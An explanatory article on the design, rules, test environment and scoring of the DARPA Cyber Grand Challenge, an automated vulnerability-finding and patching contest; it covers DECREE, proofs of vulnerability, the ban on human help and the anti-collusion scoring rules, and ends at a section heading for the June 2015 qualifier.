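# Mike Walker's design of the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and its rules

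## The 2013 plan, its two entry tracks and its prizes

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a prize contest for machines that find security flaws in software, prove that the flaws are real and repair them without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest, and Mike Walker, a program manager there, launched and led it. DARPA (2013) announced it on 22 October 2013 as the first tournament for fully automatic network defence. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines competed for a first prize of $2 million. A machine called Mayhem won, as DARPA (2016) confirmed the next morning.

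The Cyber Grand Challenge addressed the slow work that experts did by hand to deal with software flaws. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) starts from the fact that the Department of Defense uses much the same commercial operating systems and applications as private industry. People keep finding new flaws in these programs, and each flaw can set off the same cycle of intrusion, discovery, patching, distribution of the patch and recovery. Skilled analysts did the reasoning by what DARPA called "an artisan process", often spending weeks or months on a single problem. Existing automatic defences, such as intrusion detectors and vulnerability scanners, relied on signatures, small pieces of knowledge that a human analyst had worked out beforehand.

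How long it took to fix a flaw depends on when one starts counting. In the 2013 announcement, Walker spoke of days to patch a newly discovered flaw, and hoped that automation would take attacks "from zero-day to zero-second" (a zero-day attack uses a flaw for which the defenders have no fix yet). In DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014), he spoke of months between the launch of an attack and a fix reaching users everywhere. In a later statement from DARPA (2015), he spoke of up to a year. These are all press statements, and he offered no data with them.

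### Capture the flag and Mike Walker

DARPA modelled the contest on capture the flag, a game in which security experts attack and defend deliberately flawed programs. DARPA's programme booklet for the final, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, explains that each player looks after a server running identical copies of programs that the players have never seen. The programs also contain digital flags, which a player captures by exploiting a flaw on an opponent's server. The player's own server has the same flaw, which the player needs to patch before somebody else finds it. To stop players from simply switching the programs off, a referee keeps sending ordinary requests and takes points from anyone whose programs stop answering properly. The longest-running annual contest of this kind takes place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

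Walker had written problems for the DEF CON contest, played in it and helped lead teams at international level, according to the biography attached to his 2015 talk, *Machine vs. Machine*. He had worked professionally in security software and on red teams, which attack a client's systems to show the client their weaknesses. One of those teams tested American financial and energy infrastructure, and another found flaws in communications technology that DARPA was developing. He joined the agency in January 2013, nine months before the announcement.

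A DARPA program manager starts a research program and then runs it. Arati Prabhakar, the agency's director at the time, had "initiated and managed programs" as a program manager earlier in her career, according to InfoconDB's conference biography, *Dr. Arati Prabhakar*. Walker made his case for the contest in slides and talks. DARPA published the rules and the answers to competitors' questions under its name alone, and its Information Innovation Office, under Dan Kaufman, oversaw the whole program.

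### The slides of November 2013

Walker opened a set of slides dated 14 November 2013 with the question "Could a purpose built supercomputer play DEF CON Capture the Flag?" The slides are among the contest papers of DARPA (2014). Two months later, he asked the same question at the hacker conference ShmooCon in *Introducing DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (Walker, 2014).

His second slide raised a difficulty about judging and named Turing and Rice. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Henry Rice later extended the result to any non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they are secure. If a checker could determine whether any given program has an input that makes it corrupt its own memory, it could also solve Turing's problem. For any program P and input x, one can write a new program that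 safely simulates P on x and corrupts its own memory only if the simulation ends. The new program is insecure exactly when P finishes on x, so checking its security would settle whether P finishes.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so it does not rule out proving particular programs safe. It is still a problem for a contest. Organisers know which flaws they planted but not which ones they added by accident, so a judge has no complete list to score against. In the first practice round, the competing machines found and fixed flaws "never before seen by humans", according to *Implementation of Federal Prize Authority* (2015), a report from OSTP, the White House science office. Walker asked, "Can we compete when the answers required to name a victor are undecidable?"

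His answer was consensus evaluation, which means judging a defence by letting the other competitors try to break it. Walker's first model was TopCoder, a programming competition in which entrants write solutions and then attack each other's. The slide showed a few lines of binary search, the standard method for searching a sorted list, and linked to a 2006 post on Google's research blog about a bug in nearly every published version. If experts can overlook a mistake in a dozen lines for years, a panel of judges will not certify a whole network service, but rivals with a reason to look may find its flaws. DARPA followed the same logic when competitors asked what counted as a flaw, and declined to give a formal definition. Instead, a machine proved a flaw by sending an input over the network that caused an effect the referee's instruments could detect.

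Consensus evaluation ranks the competitors but doesn't certify that a patch is secure, since a patch that nobody broke may only have faced weak attackers. The method was also less familiar than the slides suggest. *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), by LegitBS, the organisers of the DEF CON contest, described a rule for the final as "a massive new development" for capture the flag because it would require each machine to analyse the repaired programs its opponents had fielded. DARPA's answers to competitors cite "Shannon's Maxim" for this rule, the principle that a defender should assume the enemy knows the system.

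Walker's slogan for the software was "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software". The programs in capture the flag are artificial network services, small and used only once, but players need real analysis skills to understand them because they have no prior knowledge of them. His example was a program from the hardest tier of the 2007 DEF CON qualifier, in which a hidden condition released a lock (the device that keeps two parts of a program from touching the same data together) and corrupted memory, but only if the timing was right. InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge* reported that he argued for synthetic programs more bluntly on a press call in December 2013. He said unknown software and protocols would keep the measurement from being "polluted" by what a team already knew, so that the score reflected a machine's capacity to adapt. For the same reason, DARPA later built a separate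 operating environment, DECREE, for the contest.

Another group of slides laid out how a human player works, from analysing a program to writing defences, and marked which steps existing tools could already do. These tools included fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of odd input until it fails, and symbolic execution, which works out what input would lead a program down a given path. Some existed only as academic papers, others as commercial products, and nobody had a machine that combined them. In AFCEA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Aims to Create Computing Revolution*, Walker said that the field felt close to a breakthrough and that "these prototypes don't exist".

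Walker used chess to support the claim that a contest could bring them about. His chart plotted chess programs on the rating scale for human players from the 1960s onwards. In 1970 the programs got a tournament of their own, and in 1977 one of them beat a grandmaster, Michael Stean, though in a fast game. Walker described the years between as an "innovation explosion through measurable dominance". Programmers had their programs store positions already examined and search a little deeper at each pass, and they added libraries of openings and endgames. In his account, this happened because regular winners showed everybody which techniques worked. He closed with a 1977 remark by Monroe Newborn, president of the International Computer Chess Association, that grandmasters used to come to computer tournaments to laugh, now came to watch, and would soon "come to learn".

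The comparison with chess works well for how a league speeds up research, but less well for measurement. Nobody disputes who won a game of chess, and chess programs earned a place on the human scale by playing humans. OSTP wrote that the contest would let the Department of Defense measure machines by the rating it already accepted for human analysts, but a tournament among machines can by itself only rank them against each other.

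DARPA's stated aim in the rules was automation with "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human experts", but Walker was more cautious about the first generation. According to the abstract of his 2015 talk, it would be unable to compete meaningfully with experts or defend working networks. On the press call, he compared the entrants to the self-driving vehicles in DARPA's 2004 desert race, which were not ready for the highway. AFCEA reported his warning that the project could fail entirely.

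### Five Areas of Excellence

DARPA turned the general aim into five abilities, which the rules call Areas of Excellence. A team's machine, or cyber reasoning system, had to show them on challenge binaries, the compiled test programs that DARPA supplied:

1. Autonomous analysis: understanding the software without human help.
2. Autonomous patching: removing security flaws from it.
3. Autonomous vulnerability scanning: constructing input which, when sent over a network, proves that a competitor's copy has a flaw.
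4. Autonomous service resiliency: keeping the software available and working as intended.
5. Autonomous network defence: discovering and blocking attacks from the position of a security device on the network.

Areas 1 to 4 applied to both the qualifying event and the final. Network defence applied only to the final. In the qualifier, the machines received a collection of programs and sent back their results, with no live network to guard. Analysis earned no points of its own. When DARPA explained the scoring in March 2014, it tied each factor in the formula to one or more of the other four areas, so a machine gained nothing from understanding a program unless it acted on that understanding.

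### Two ways in

Teams could enter on the proposal track, funded by DARPA contracts, or on the open track, at their own expense. DARPA scored and ranked teams on both tracks by the same criteria.

| | Proposal track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Competitive proposal | Two-step application, no entry fee |
| Before the qualifying event | $750,000 for a 12-month phase | No money |
| On reaching the final | $750,000 for a second 12-month phase | Anticipated prize of $750,000 |
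| Rights in the software | Government purpose rights in funded work | No government claim |
| First prize in the final | $2 million | $2 million |
| Most a winner could receive | $3.5 million | $2.75 million |

The last row adds up the anticipated amounts. A funded winner would collect $1.5 million from two contract phases plus the $2 million first prize, while an open-track winner would collect the $750,000 finalist's prize plus the same first prize. The whole difference arises in the first year. Funded teams could not win the finalist's prize, but their second contract phase was worth the same sum, so both kinds of finalist could receive the same amounts from the qualifying event onwards.

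In return for the extra $750,000, a funded team gave the government "government purpose rights" in its software. These let the government use the software and pass it to contractors for government work, while the developer kept the commercial rights. On the open track, DARPA claimed no rights in the machines' software, but it reserved the data that machines transmitted during the events. It also planned to put the logs of the final, including the modified programs, in the public domain.

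Team members could be of any nationality and any age, though minors needed a guardian's permission. But the legal entrant, who would receive the prize, had to be a US citizen, a permanent resident or a private organisation incorporated and mainly doing business in the United States. In October 2014 DARPA confirmed that a foreign national could enter through a US company if the company met the rules. DARPA barred federal bodies, its own staff and their households, anyone on the US sanctions list, and anyone it was paying to build the contest.

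### Prizes, field and cost

The final carried prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. DARPA's *Announcement of Competition under the America COMPETES Act* (2013), issued under a federal law that lets agencies offer prizes, listed these as anticipated amounts. A footnote in the rules adds a further caveat: "Trophies will be substituted for cash prizes in the absence of sufficient funds." By April 2015, OSTP put the cash prizes at up to $9.75 million, which is the $3.75 million for the final plus $750,000 for each of eight finalists. Funded teams could not take the finalist's prize, so the total would have reached that amount only if all eight finalists came from the open track.

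According to OSTP, the reason for using a prize was to reach a wider range of participants. Most registrants had never worked with the Department of Defense. On 3 June 2014, when the contest formally began, DARPA counted 35 registered teams. Seven had funding: For All Secure, GrammaTech, Lekkertech, SIFT, SRI, Trail of Bits and the University of California, Berkeley. Registration stayed open until November, and the total reached 104.

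DARPA issued a separate call for proposals to build the contest. Washington Technology's *DARPA plans cyber capture the flag competition* (2014) reported that DARPA expected to make several awards, worth up to $2 million, for writing the test programs, and one of $1 million for controls and sensors to protect the competition's integrity. Eagle's *Cyber Grand Challenge* proposed that the Naval Postgraduate School design infrastructure for a contest modelled on the DEF CON game. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a Navy systems command also took part. OSTP stressed that no single body was carrying out the work, which is a reason for caution about calling the finished design Walker's.

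Walker's staff page at Microsoft, his later employer, calls the Cyber Grand Challenge a "two-year $58M contest". The page gives no breakdown, but the announced amounts allow a rough one. Seven funded teams at $750,000 each come to $5.25 million for the first phase. The three funded finalists add $2.25 million in contracts, the four unfunded finalists add $3 million in prizes, and the final adds $3.75 million. On those figures, the competitors received about $14 million, or about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest presumably paid for building and running the contest.

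## The 2014 test environment and the ban on human help

DARPA released DECREE, the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, at the formal start of the contest on 3 June 2014. DECREE, an open-source layer on top of Linux, implemented the "alternative software ecosystem" that Walker's slides had described the previous November. It uses its own executable format, so a program built for the contest will not run on an ordinary computer.

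DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) gives the reasoning in one of its first answers, dated 7 November 2013. Knowledge of the operating system was outside the scope of the contest, in line with Walker's case for synthetic programs. DARPA kept one familiar element, the 32-bit Intel processor, so that more teams could take part.

### Seven system calls

A program uses system calls to ask the operating system for things it cannot do alone, such as reading from the network. Linux has several hundred of them, while DARPA gave DECREE seven. Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017), in *Rise of the HaCRS*, matched each one to a rough Linux equivalent:

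| Call | What it does | Linux equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| terminate | Ends the program and reports a status number | exit |
| transmit | Sends bytes through an open channel | write |
| receive | Reads bytes from an open channel | read |
| fdwait | Waits until a channel is ready for use or time runs out | select |
| allocate | Obtains a block of memory | mmap |
| deallocate | Gives a block of memory back | munmap |
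| random | Fills a block of memory with random bytes | getrandom |

The short list of system calls made analysis easier because a tool that predicts a program's behaviour needs a model of every call the program can make. A call that opens a file is hard to model, since the file could contain anything.

DECREE programs cannot open, create or change files. Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS) called this "the price of idempotency". Given the same starting conditions and input, a DECREE program runs the same instructions and accesses the same memory every time. A machine that finds a crash can therefore reproduce it, and a referee who repeats a test should get the same verdict. The random call could have made results vary, so DARPA started the random number generator from the same seed whenever it ran the same test on different teams' programs.

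DECREE also starts a fresh copy of a program for every connection and discards it when the connection ends. The copies share no memory or storage, so an attack has to succeed within a single connection, and a machine does not have to account for the effects of earlier ones.

In the final, the programs could not open outgoing connections. A competitor had asked whether a repaired program could contact a remote server or the team's machine while it ran. Because it could not, its defenses had to be built into the program itself. A hijacked program also had no direct way to reach another computer.

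Trail of Bits' *cb multios* also lists threads and signals among the omissions. Threads are parts of one program that run concurrently in the same memory, and their timing can vary from run to run. Signals let the operating system interrupt a program. Leaving both out made each program's execution easier to follow, but it risked excluding timing flaws, which DARPA wanted in the contest. DARPA therefore let a challenge set contain several programs that ran separately and exchanged messages through channels connected in advance.

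The private format also had a safety benefit. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the infrastructure team's archive of the contest, notes that flaws in these programs have no effect in the real world. DARPA could therefore publish the programs with working attacks on them without endangering anybody's computer.

Trail of Bits, one of the funded teams, complained that DECREE's omissions made the programs incompatible with most existing analysis tools, and later adapted the programs to run on Linux and OS X. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who built on a finalist's machine, wrote that the custom system made participants' work easier. Both views can be right, because a team had to adapt its tools to DECREE but then had very little operating system to model.

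DARPA also discouraged teams from seeking advantages in the underlying Linux system. In March 2015 a competitor reported a way to obtain memory that Linux would not count as used. DARPA answered that "DECREE is not Linux" but a specification, and that the Linux version was one implementation of it. In June 2016 it declined to name an official kernel (the core of the operating system) for the final because it planned to keep installing security fixes up to and during the event. Any quirk of the kernel or hardware that a team's machine depended on might disappear.

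### What a challenge binary contained

A challenge binary was a small network service written in C or a related language. The machines received only the compiled version, without the names and comments that explain the code. *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, DARPA's guidance for the contractors who wrote the programs, required each program to contain at least one hidden flaw that an attacker could reach by sending data over the network.

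The flaws were mostly memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. In November 2013 DARPA listed 39 relevant types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE. They included writing past the end of a block of memory, using a block after releasing it, and letting a number grow until it wraps round to a small or negative value. DARPA called the list a starting point, and machines could score with any flaw they proved.

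The programs did realistic jobs, such as transferring files or handling remote logins, but their authors had to invent the protocols, the rules by which two computers talk. Schmidt's *Final Event Style Sample Challenge* describes a parody of the web's protocol called the Cyborg Text Transfer Protocol, with a "reverse Turing test" to keep humans out. DARPA also barred contractors from sharing code with each other and let each contractor reuse only its general library functions. Studying one program in advance would therefore give a machine little help with the next.

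Along with the flawed program, each author had to supply at least one reference proof for every planted flaw and a patched version that resisted those proofs. DARPA's *Building a Challenge Binary* explains how authors marked the lines that differed, so that one set of source files produced both versions. An automatic test then checked that the proofs crashed the flawed version but not the patched one, and that both versions passed all the service polls.

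This test showed that the planted flaws were real and could be repaired without breaking the program. It could not rule out accidental flaws in the patched version.

For the final, DARPA banned handwritten polls and required a generator that could produce at least a million different ones. DARPA's *Understanding Poll Generators* explains that authors needed a large number of tests that were all different and repeatable. Variety also guards against a machine submitting a replacement that only gives the expected answers to a few fixed tests. The generator could not run the challenge binary to find the right answers, so authors had to write that logic a second time.

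The programmers who wrote challenges for the final rated each flaw easy, medium or hard to find, to prove and to fix. A program had to be easy enough for some machine to make progress but hard enough to separate good machines from bad ones. DARPA wanted a range "from challenging to beyond state-of-the-art" and tested the submissions against existing analysis tools.

### A cadet's first C program

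One released sample, CADET_00001, shows how the parts fit together. It checks whether a piece of text is a palindrome, which reads the same backwards. A West Point cadet wrote it as a summer intern in 2014, and it was his first C program. According to Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge*, DARPA intended it as an example of a very simple service with a very simple flaw.

The program sets aside 64 bytes for the text but reads up to 128 bytes at a time. The space is on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the address the program returns to when it finishes its current task. A long enough text runs past the 64 bytes and can overwrite that address. The program then tries to continue from a meaningless location and crashes.

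The simplest repair is to read no more than 64 bytes. A machine has to make this change in the compiled program, for example by altering the number that sets the limit or inserting a check before the text is stored. The repaired program must still recognise palindromes, or it will fail its service polls.

During the qualifier, one team had trouble proving even this flaw. They reported that a long text crashed CADET_00001 when they sent it by hand, but not when they submitted it as a proof. DARPA's *Event FAQ* traced the difference to timing. The program sends a message before it reads anything, and the team's proof sometimes sent its text and closed the connection too soon. The program then failed to deliver its message and exited normally without reading the text. A working proof therefore has to handle the whole exchange of messages correctly, as well as supply the input that causes the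 crash.

### What counted as proof

In the qualifier, a proof of vulnerability was a script of messages that made a challenge binary crash in a way typical of memory corruption. Lunge Technology lists three crashes that counted: a segmentation fault (touching forbidden memory), an illegal instruction, and a bus error (an invalid kind of memory access). The real-world equivalent is a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a service offline. Some of these crashes could have led to worse attacks, but DARPA said it did not intend to prove that they could.

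The final event (CFE) set a higher standard. A proof was now a small program, and DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* defines two ways for it to succeed.

The first way was to take control of two registers, the small storage cells inside a processor. One was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other was a general-purpose register that the attacker chose. The proof specified which bits it could control, at least 20 of the 32 in each register. The referee's software replied with values for those bits, and the attacked program then had to crash with those values in the registers. If the values are random, an accidental crash would match the minimum 40 bits about once in a trillion tries. This proof represents an attacker taking over a program, because whoever controls the instruction pointer can often make the program run code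 of their choice.

The second way was to steal data. DARPA placed a "flag page" of 4,096 random bytes in each program's memory and changed the contents for every connection. The proof had to report any four neighbouring bytes from the page. Such a group can start at 4,093 positions and have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a guess would succeed roughly once in a million tries. This proof represents the theft of passwords or encryption keys from a server's memory, as in the Heartbleed flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014.

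A team could have tried to prevent such theft by erasing the page, so DARPA encouraged authors to have their programs use it, for instance as a list of login details or the map of a maze. The service polls could then check that a repaired program still used the page properly.

The new definition also changed what a repair had to achieve. Some defences turn an attempted takeover into a plain crash. These defences did not help in the qualifier, where a crash counted as proof. DARPA had warned competitors in July 2014 that blocking an attacker's code would not necessarily protect their score. In the final, the same defences could defeat the first kind of proof by keeping the attacker from controlling the two values.

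### How realistic the programs were

A palindrome checker that cannot open a file is very different from the software the Department of Defense runs. Competitors made similar complaints. In May 2015, one argued that the limits on memory use were unrealistic because the programs were so small that any added defence increased their memory use by a large proportion.

DARPA said in 2013 that the contest tested reasoning about programs, not knowledge of an operating system. This is a good answer to concerns about whether the missing files and invented protocols were fair. But it does not show that a machine that succeeds in DECREE would also succeed on a real system, where files, threads and shared libraries add to the difficulty of analysis.

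The objection about size is weaker, because CADET_00001 was unusually simple. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues noted that DECREE did not limit the complexity of the programs, which ranged from text-based games to web servers and design software. In *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus*, Maroneze (2019) counted more than five million lines of code in over 240 programs. That is an average of about 20,000 lines per program, but the count includes large data tables and many copies of the same library code, so the average amount of original code is smaller.

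Authors also brought in problems from real software. Williams, who wrote programs for the final, simulated a file system inside a program's memory, with a flaw that let an attacker read the flag page. Another sample recreated the Windows flaw MS08-067, according to Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples*. The Conficker worm had used that flaw to spread, and it inspired a program in the qualifier too.

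DARPA insisted that defenders work under realistic conditions. In June 2016 a competitor found that badly chosen filters could overload its network security device and slow down every program behind it, and asked for a separate device for each challenge set. DARPA refused, saying that real defenders have to cope with load and competition for resources.

### The ban on human help

The rules required full automation in both events. People could not help with any "cyber reasoning process", including working out how a program functioned and writing a patch. DARPA could disqualify a team for breaking the rule, and it kept secret how it checked for violations. The only exception was the Trials, rehearsals before the final for which DARPA handed out the programs in advance and let teams prepare patches by hand.

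The rule was hard to apply because machines can break down for reasons unrelated to how they analyse programs. Before the qualifier, competitors sent DARPA a list of nine situations, from restarting a server to finding a crash by hand, and said they were unsure about four of them. DARPA replied on 6 May 2015 that the issue was "clear-cut". Under the test it gave them, any knowledge a person gained by analysing the contest programs was "fruit of the poisonous tree", and nobody who had that knowledge could change the machine. The phrase comes from American law, where courts can exclude evidence that the police found as a result of an illegal search.

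Three of DARPA's examples show where the line fell:

- **Restarting a server after a power failure.** This was acceptable, since the person had learned nothing about the contest programs.
- **Fixing a crash in the team's machine.** This was acceptable if the person found the mistake by reading the machine's own code. A record of the crash was also fair to use, as long as it revealed nothing useful about the contest programs.
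- **Debugging with the contest programs.** If a person used a debugger to discover that the machine had missed a crash in a challenge binary, then corrected the machine and restarted it, the team had broken the rule.

Whether the rules allowed a person to fix a mistake in the machine therefore depended on how that person had learned of it. This principle is sensible but was hard to enforce, since teams competed in the qualifier over the internet from their own premises. DARPA's one check that did not depend on trust was to visit a team with new programs before inviting it to the final, and watch the machine deal with them.

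For the final, DARPA considered letting people step in. On 1 September 2015 it asked for public comments on the length and number of rounds and on four possible policies:

1. A team could disconnect its machine and debug it at any time. It would score nothing meanwhile, and afterwards it could earn no more points from any challenge set it had already seen.
2. Scheduled breaks for debugging would divide the final into stages, each with new challenge sets.
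3. The machines would run entirely alone, and nobody could correct even a catastrophic error.
4. People could work with the machines for an initial period to make sure they ran properly, and then had to leave them alone.

DARPA chose the third. After considering the comments and watching the machines in rehearsals and practice matches, it announced on 27 May 2016, ten weeks before the final, that "All rounds of CFE will be computed autonomously". This made the final stricter than the qualifier, in which a person could at least restart a server. The final also tested whether a machine could keep running despite its own faults for about ten hours, which was not among the five Areas of Excellence. A machine with better analysis could lose because of a software error that its builders would have fixed in minutes.

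Competitors had expected this. In October 2015 one asked DARPA to recommend a way to achieve full autonomy, and DARPA declined. By May 2016 another team was running its machine with a "Chaos Monkey", a tool that randomly corrupted memory, stopped programs and shut down whole computers. The team worried that this hurt its results in practice matches, and DARPA assured it that those results would not count.

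## Scoring and the qualifying event of June 2015

DARPA wanted both the competing machines and the judging to work without people. The infrastructure team designed the scoring formula, and four of its members later explained its aims in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). The score was meant to favour no particular method, resist collusion between teams, reflect the pressures on real security products, and be something a computer could calculate without an expert's opinion.

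### The formula

For each challenge set, a team's score was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the replacement binary still worked. Security measured how well the binary resisted attack, and was either 0 or a number between 1 and 2. Evaluation was 2 if the machine had proved a flaw in the original program and 1 otherwise. A team's total was the sum of its scores over all the challenge sets.

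Price and colleagues multiplied the factors to signal that all three mattered equally and that a team could not win by excelling at only one. The simplest way to make a program secure is to have it ignore all input. Adding the factors would have let such a program keep its security points, but multiplying them by its availability of 0 gives a total of 0.

### Availability

Availability was the lower of two numbers, one for retained function and one for performance. Retained function depended on the share of service polls that the replacement passed, and DARPA promised at least 1,000 polls for each replacement. Performance depended on the largest of three overheads relative to a reference version: extra processor time, extra memory, and a quarter of the extra file size.

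A replacement lost nothing as long as this largest overhead stayed within 10%, so time and memory could each grow by 10% and the file by 40%. Beyond that, the performance score fell along a curve that DARPA described as "faster-than-linear". In the graph that Price and colleagues published, the score reaches zero at an overhead of 100%, which means twice the time, twice the memory or five times the file size. A similar curve applied to the service polls, so a program that passed 90% of them scored less than 0.9. The team chose steep curves to separate the better machines from each other.

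Each replacement was penalized only for its worst problem. A machine could use up all three allowances at once without penalty, and a replacement that was both slow and faulty was penalized for whichever was worse.

DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for competitors, shows how to estimate the overheads. For time, a team divided the replacement's total processor time over all the polls by the reference version's total and subtracted one. The memory overhead was the average of two such ratios, one for peak memory use and the other for the number of times the program touched a page (a block of 4,096 bytes) that the system had not yet set up for it.

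The sources disagree about which version of a program was the reference for scoring. Price and colleagues describe a comparison with the original, flawed program. According to the guide, official scoring used the version that the program's author had patched, and competitors could use the unpatched one as an approximation. DARPA told competitors the same in May 2015. The patched version was very probably the reference, because both DARPA documents date from the contest and one addresses the difference directly.

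DARPA presented this baseline as a way to measure machines against human experts. It compares only the computing resources used by a machine's repair and a person's, and the person had planted the flaw, so they already knew where it was.

### Security and evaluation

Security combined two tests. The first, called Reference, was the share of the author's reference proofs that the replacement blocked. The second, called Consensus, was 1 if no competitor's proof worked against the replacement and 0 if any did. The formula was:

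security = 1 + (Reference + Consensus) / 2

There was one exception. If the replacement blocked no reference proof at all, security was 0, and so was the whole score.

Suppose a replacement runs 8% slower than the reference version, uses 6% more memory, is 32% larger and passes every poll. A quarter of 32% is 8%, so the largest overhead is 8% and availability is 1. The replacement blocks one of the author's two reference proofs (0.5), but a rival's proof succeeds against it (0), so security is 1 + (0.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25. If the machine also submitted a working proof against the original program, evaluation doubles the score to 2.5.

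| What the machine submitted | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect repair and a working proof | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The partial repair above and a working proof | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Perfect repair, no proof | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unrepaired program and a working proof | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrepaired program, no proof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The partial repair with a proof beats the perfect repair without one, and the same is true of any repair that keeps full availability and blocks at least one reference proof. Its security is above 1, so a working proof lifts the score above 2, the most that a purely defensive machine could get. Price and colleagues wanted to reward finding flaws without shutting out defensive entries. They left room for defence, but after blocking one reference proof, a machine gained more from proving a flaw than from improving its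 repair any further.

The scorers also tried each team's proof against every rival's replacement for the same program, and a rival whose replacement failed lost the Consensus half of its bonus.

Consensus evaluation played a smaller role in the qualifier than Walker's slides had suggested. Reference proofs, which relied on the challenge authors' knowledge of the flaws they had planted, decided whether a replacement scored at all. Competitors' attacks could change the security score by only half a point.

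### What changed in March 2014

DARPA published a draft of the scoring on 17 December 2013, took public comments until 14 February 2014 and released the revised rules on 10 March. The draft had the same three factors and security formula, but lacked the exception for programs that blocked no reference proof.

Under the draft rules, a team could have scored by returning every program unchanged. Its availability and evaluation scores would each have been 1 and its security score at least 1, giving it at least one point per challenge set. It would have received 1.5 points for any program that no competitor broke. The March rules reduced all of these scores to zero.

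Price and colleagues connect this change to an exercise in which they looked for ways to score well without advancing the field. They imagined teams that did nothing, only attacked, only defended or mixed their strategies, and revised the formula where one of these teams would have scored too high. The change also fits DARPA's contest rules, which required a machine to mitigate a flaw in at least one program to score above zero.

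The March version also gave figures for the performance allowances and limited scoring to one proof per program from each team. After that the formula stayed fixed. When a competitor later asked for periodic updates, DARPA refused because everyone had been given the same chance to comment and a mid-contest change would damage confidence.

### Four ways to cheat

Anyone eligible could enter the qualifier over the internet, so the organisers worried that one competitor might register several sham teams. The rules forbade this, but DARPA did not want to depend on catching it. On 6 May 2015, four weeks before the event, DARPA described four ways to attack the scoring and used them to explain rules that competitors had questioned.

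The first was "PoV stuffing" (PoV stands for proof of vulnerability). A machine that had found one flaw could send thousands of proofs of it, each with slightly different contents, without using sham teams. To reward extra proofs fairly, DARPA would have had to decide which showed separate flaws, but it had already declined to define a flaw. It therefore accepted only one proof per program.

In the second attack, sham teams submitted replacements with new flaws that only someone with a secret key could trigger. The main team, which knew the key, would then pretend to discover them. This would have raised the main team's score if a proof had earned more points for each replacement it broke, but DARPA gave credit only for breaking the original program.

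The third attack targeted the list of reference proofs. Competitors had asked why DARPA did not add proofs of machine-discovered flaws to it. If it had, sham teams could have submitted only proofs that the main team's replacement was known to block. A replacement that blocked one of two reference proofs would score 0.5 on Reference, but with eight such proofs added, it would block nine of ten and score 0.9.

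In the fourth attack, the sham teams put the same hidden marker in all their proofs, and the main team's replacement blocked any input that contained the marker. The replacement would then appear to survive many attacks even though it repaired nothing, so DARPA made Consensus all or nothing. Blocking extra attacks added no points, and one successful proof from an honest team still removed the bonus.

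These rules made sham teams much less useful. Each sham team could still submit its own proof, which gave a cheat several attempts at breaking rivals' repairs, but a rival could lose at most the Consensus bonus this way.

Keeping machines' discoveries off the reference list also disadvantaged honest teams. A competitor pointed out that some programs in the first practice round contained flaws that no reference proof covered. A machine that repaired one of these could improve only its Consensus result, and if it missed the planted flaws, it scored nothing for the repair. DARPA said it had refined its procedures after that round, and the ranked programs in the second round had no such gap. DARPA would not let its scoring staff correct the programs, because they could see which team had submitted what.

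### The complaint about memory

The competitor who called the memory limits unrealistic in May 2015 also objected to counting memory in whole pages. Under that method, a repair that needs only a few more bytes can add a whole page to the count.

DARPA answered on 22 May that it compared replacements with a human expert's working patch, so every program had at least one known repair that met the standard. Some other defensive competitions set an absolute limit of 5% or less, while DARPA's curve took points away gradually. DARPA had opened the curve to comment in early 2014 and would not change it. It also said that human experts had traditionally been skilled at making good use of pages.

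The first argument is a fair answer to the charge that the limits were impossible to meet. It does not address the objection about pages, because a person who knows exactly where a flaw is can often fix it by changing a few bytes, while a machine that cannot locate it as precisely may need to add general protection. Price and colleagues later conceded that a single extra page might reduce availability to zero in some programs, and called the performance function "unforgiving". But they had also meant it to favour repairs aimed at the flaw over general hardening, so part of what the competitor disliked was intended.

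### Two practice rounds

DARPA held optional practice rounds on 2 December 2014 and 16 April 2015. These rounds, which had no effect on the qualifier, were the teams' main chance to check their own measurements against the official ones. DARPA refused to release the scoring software, arguing that nobody knew how to guarantee its integrity if competitors could study it for weaknesses.

After the first round, DARPA named the top seven teams in order. It published the score of every submitted file under a digital fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so teams could look up their own files without learning who had submitted the others. The scoring system had wrongly recorded one reference proof as a failure, which inflated the security scores of several replacements. A team called FuzzBomb reported the error, and DARPA posted corrected scores.

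That round also produced a tie, which DARPA broke with a provisional procedure. It recalculated the scores without file size, then without memory use, and then without any performance penalty. If teams were still tied, it removed the points for proofs, and only then ranked them by proofs alone. A competitor suggested removing the proof points first to encourage purely defensive machines, and DARPA replied that the first four steps already gave defence more weight.

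Processor time was hard for teams to measure. DARPA's sensor stopped the clock whenever a program handed control to the operating system, while the Linux clock sometimes counted part of the system's own work. DARPA gave the teams a more precise tool and ran the programs from the first practice round 100 times with both methods. The overheads differed by 0.5% on average, which is small next to a 10% allowance, but the gap grew for programs that made many system calls.

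Price and colleagues later thought they had been too secretive about the measurements. They had left teams to work out the effects of their own techniques from practice scores, partly to stop teams from gaming the measurements. As a result, some teams modelled the measurements wrongly.

### Twenty-four hours in June

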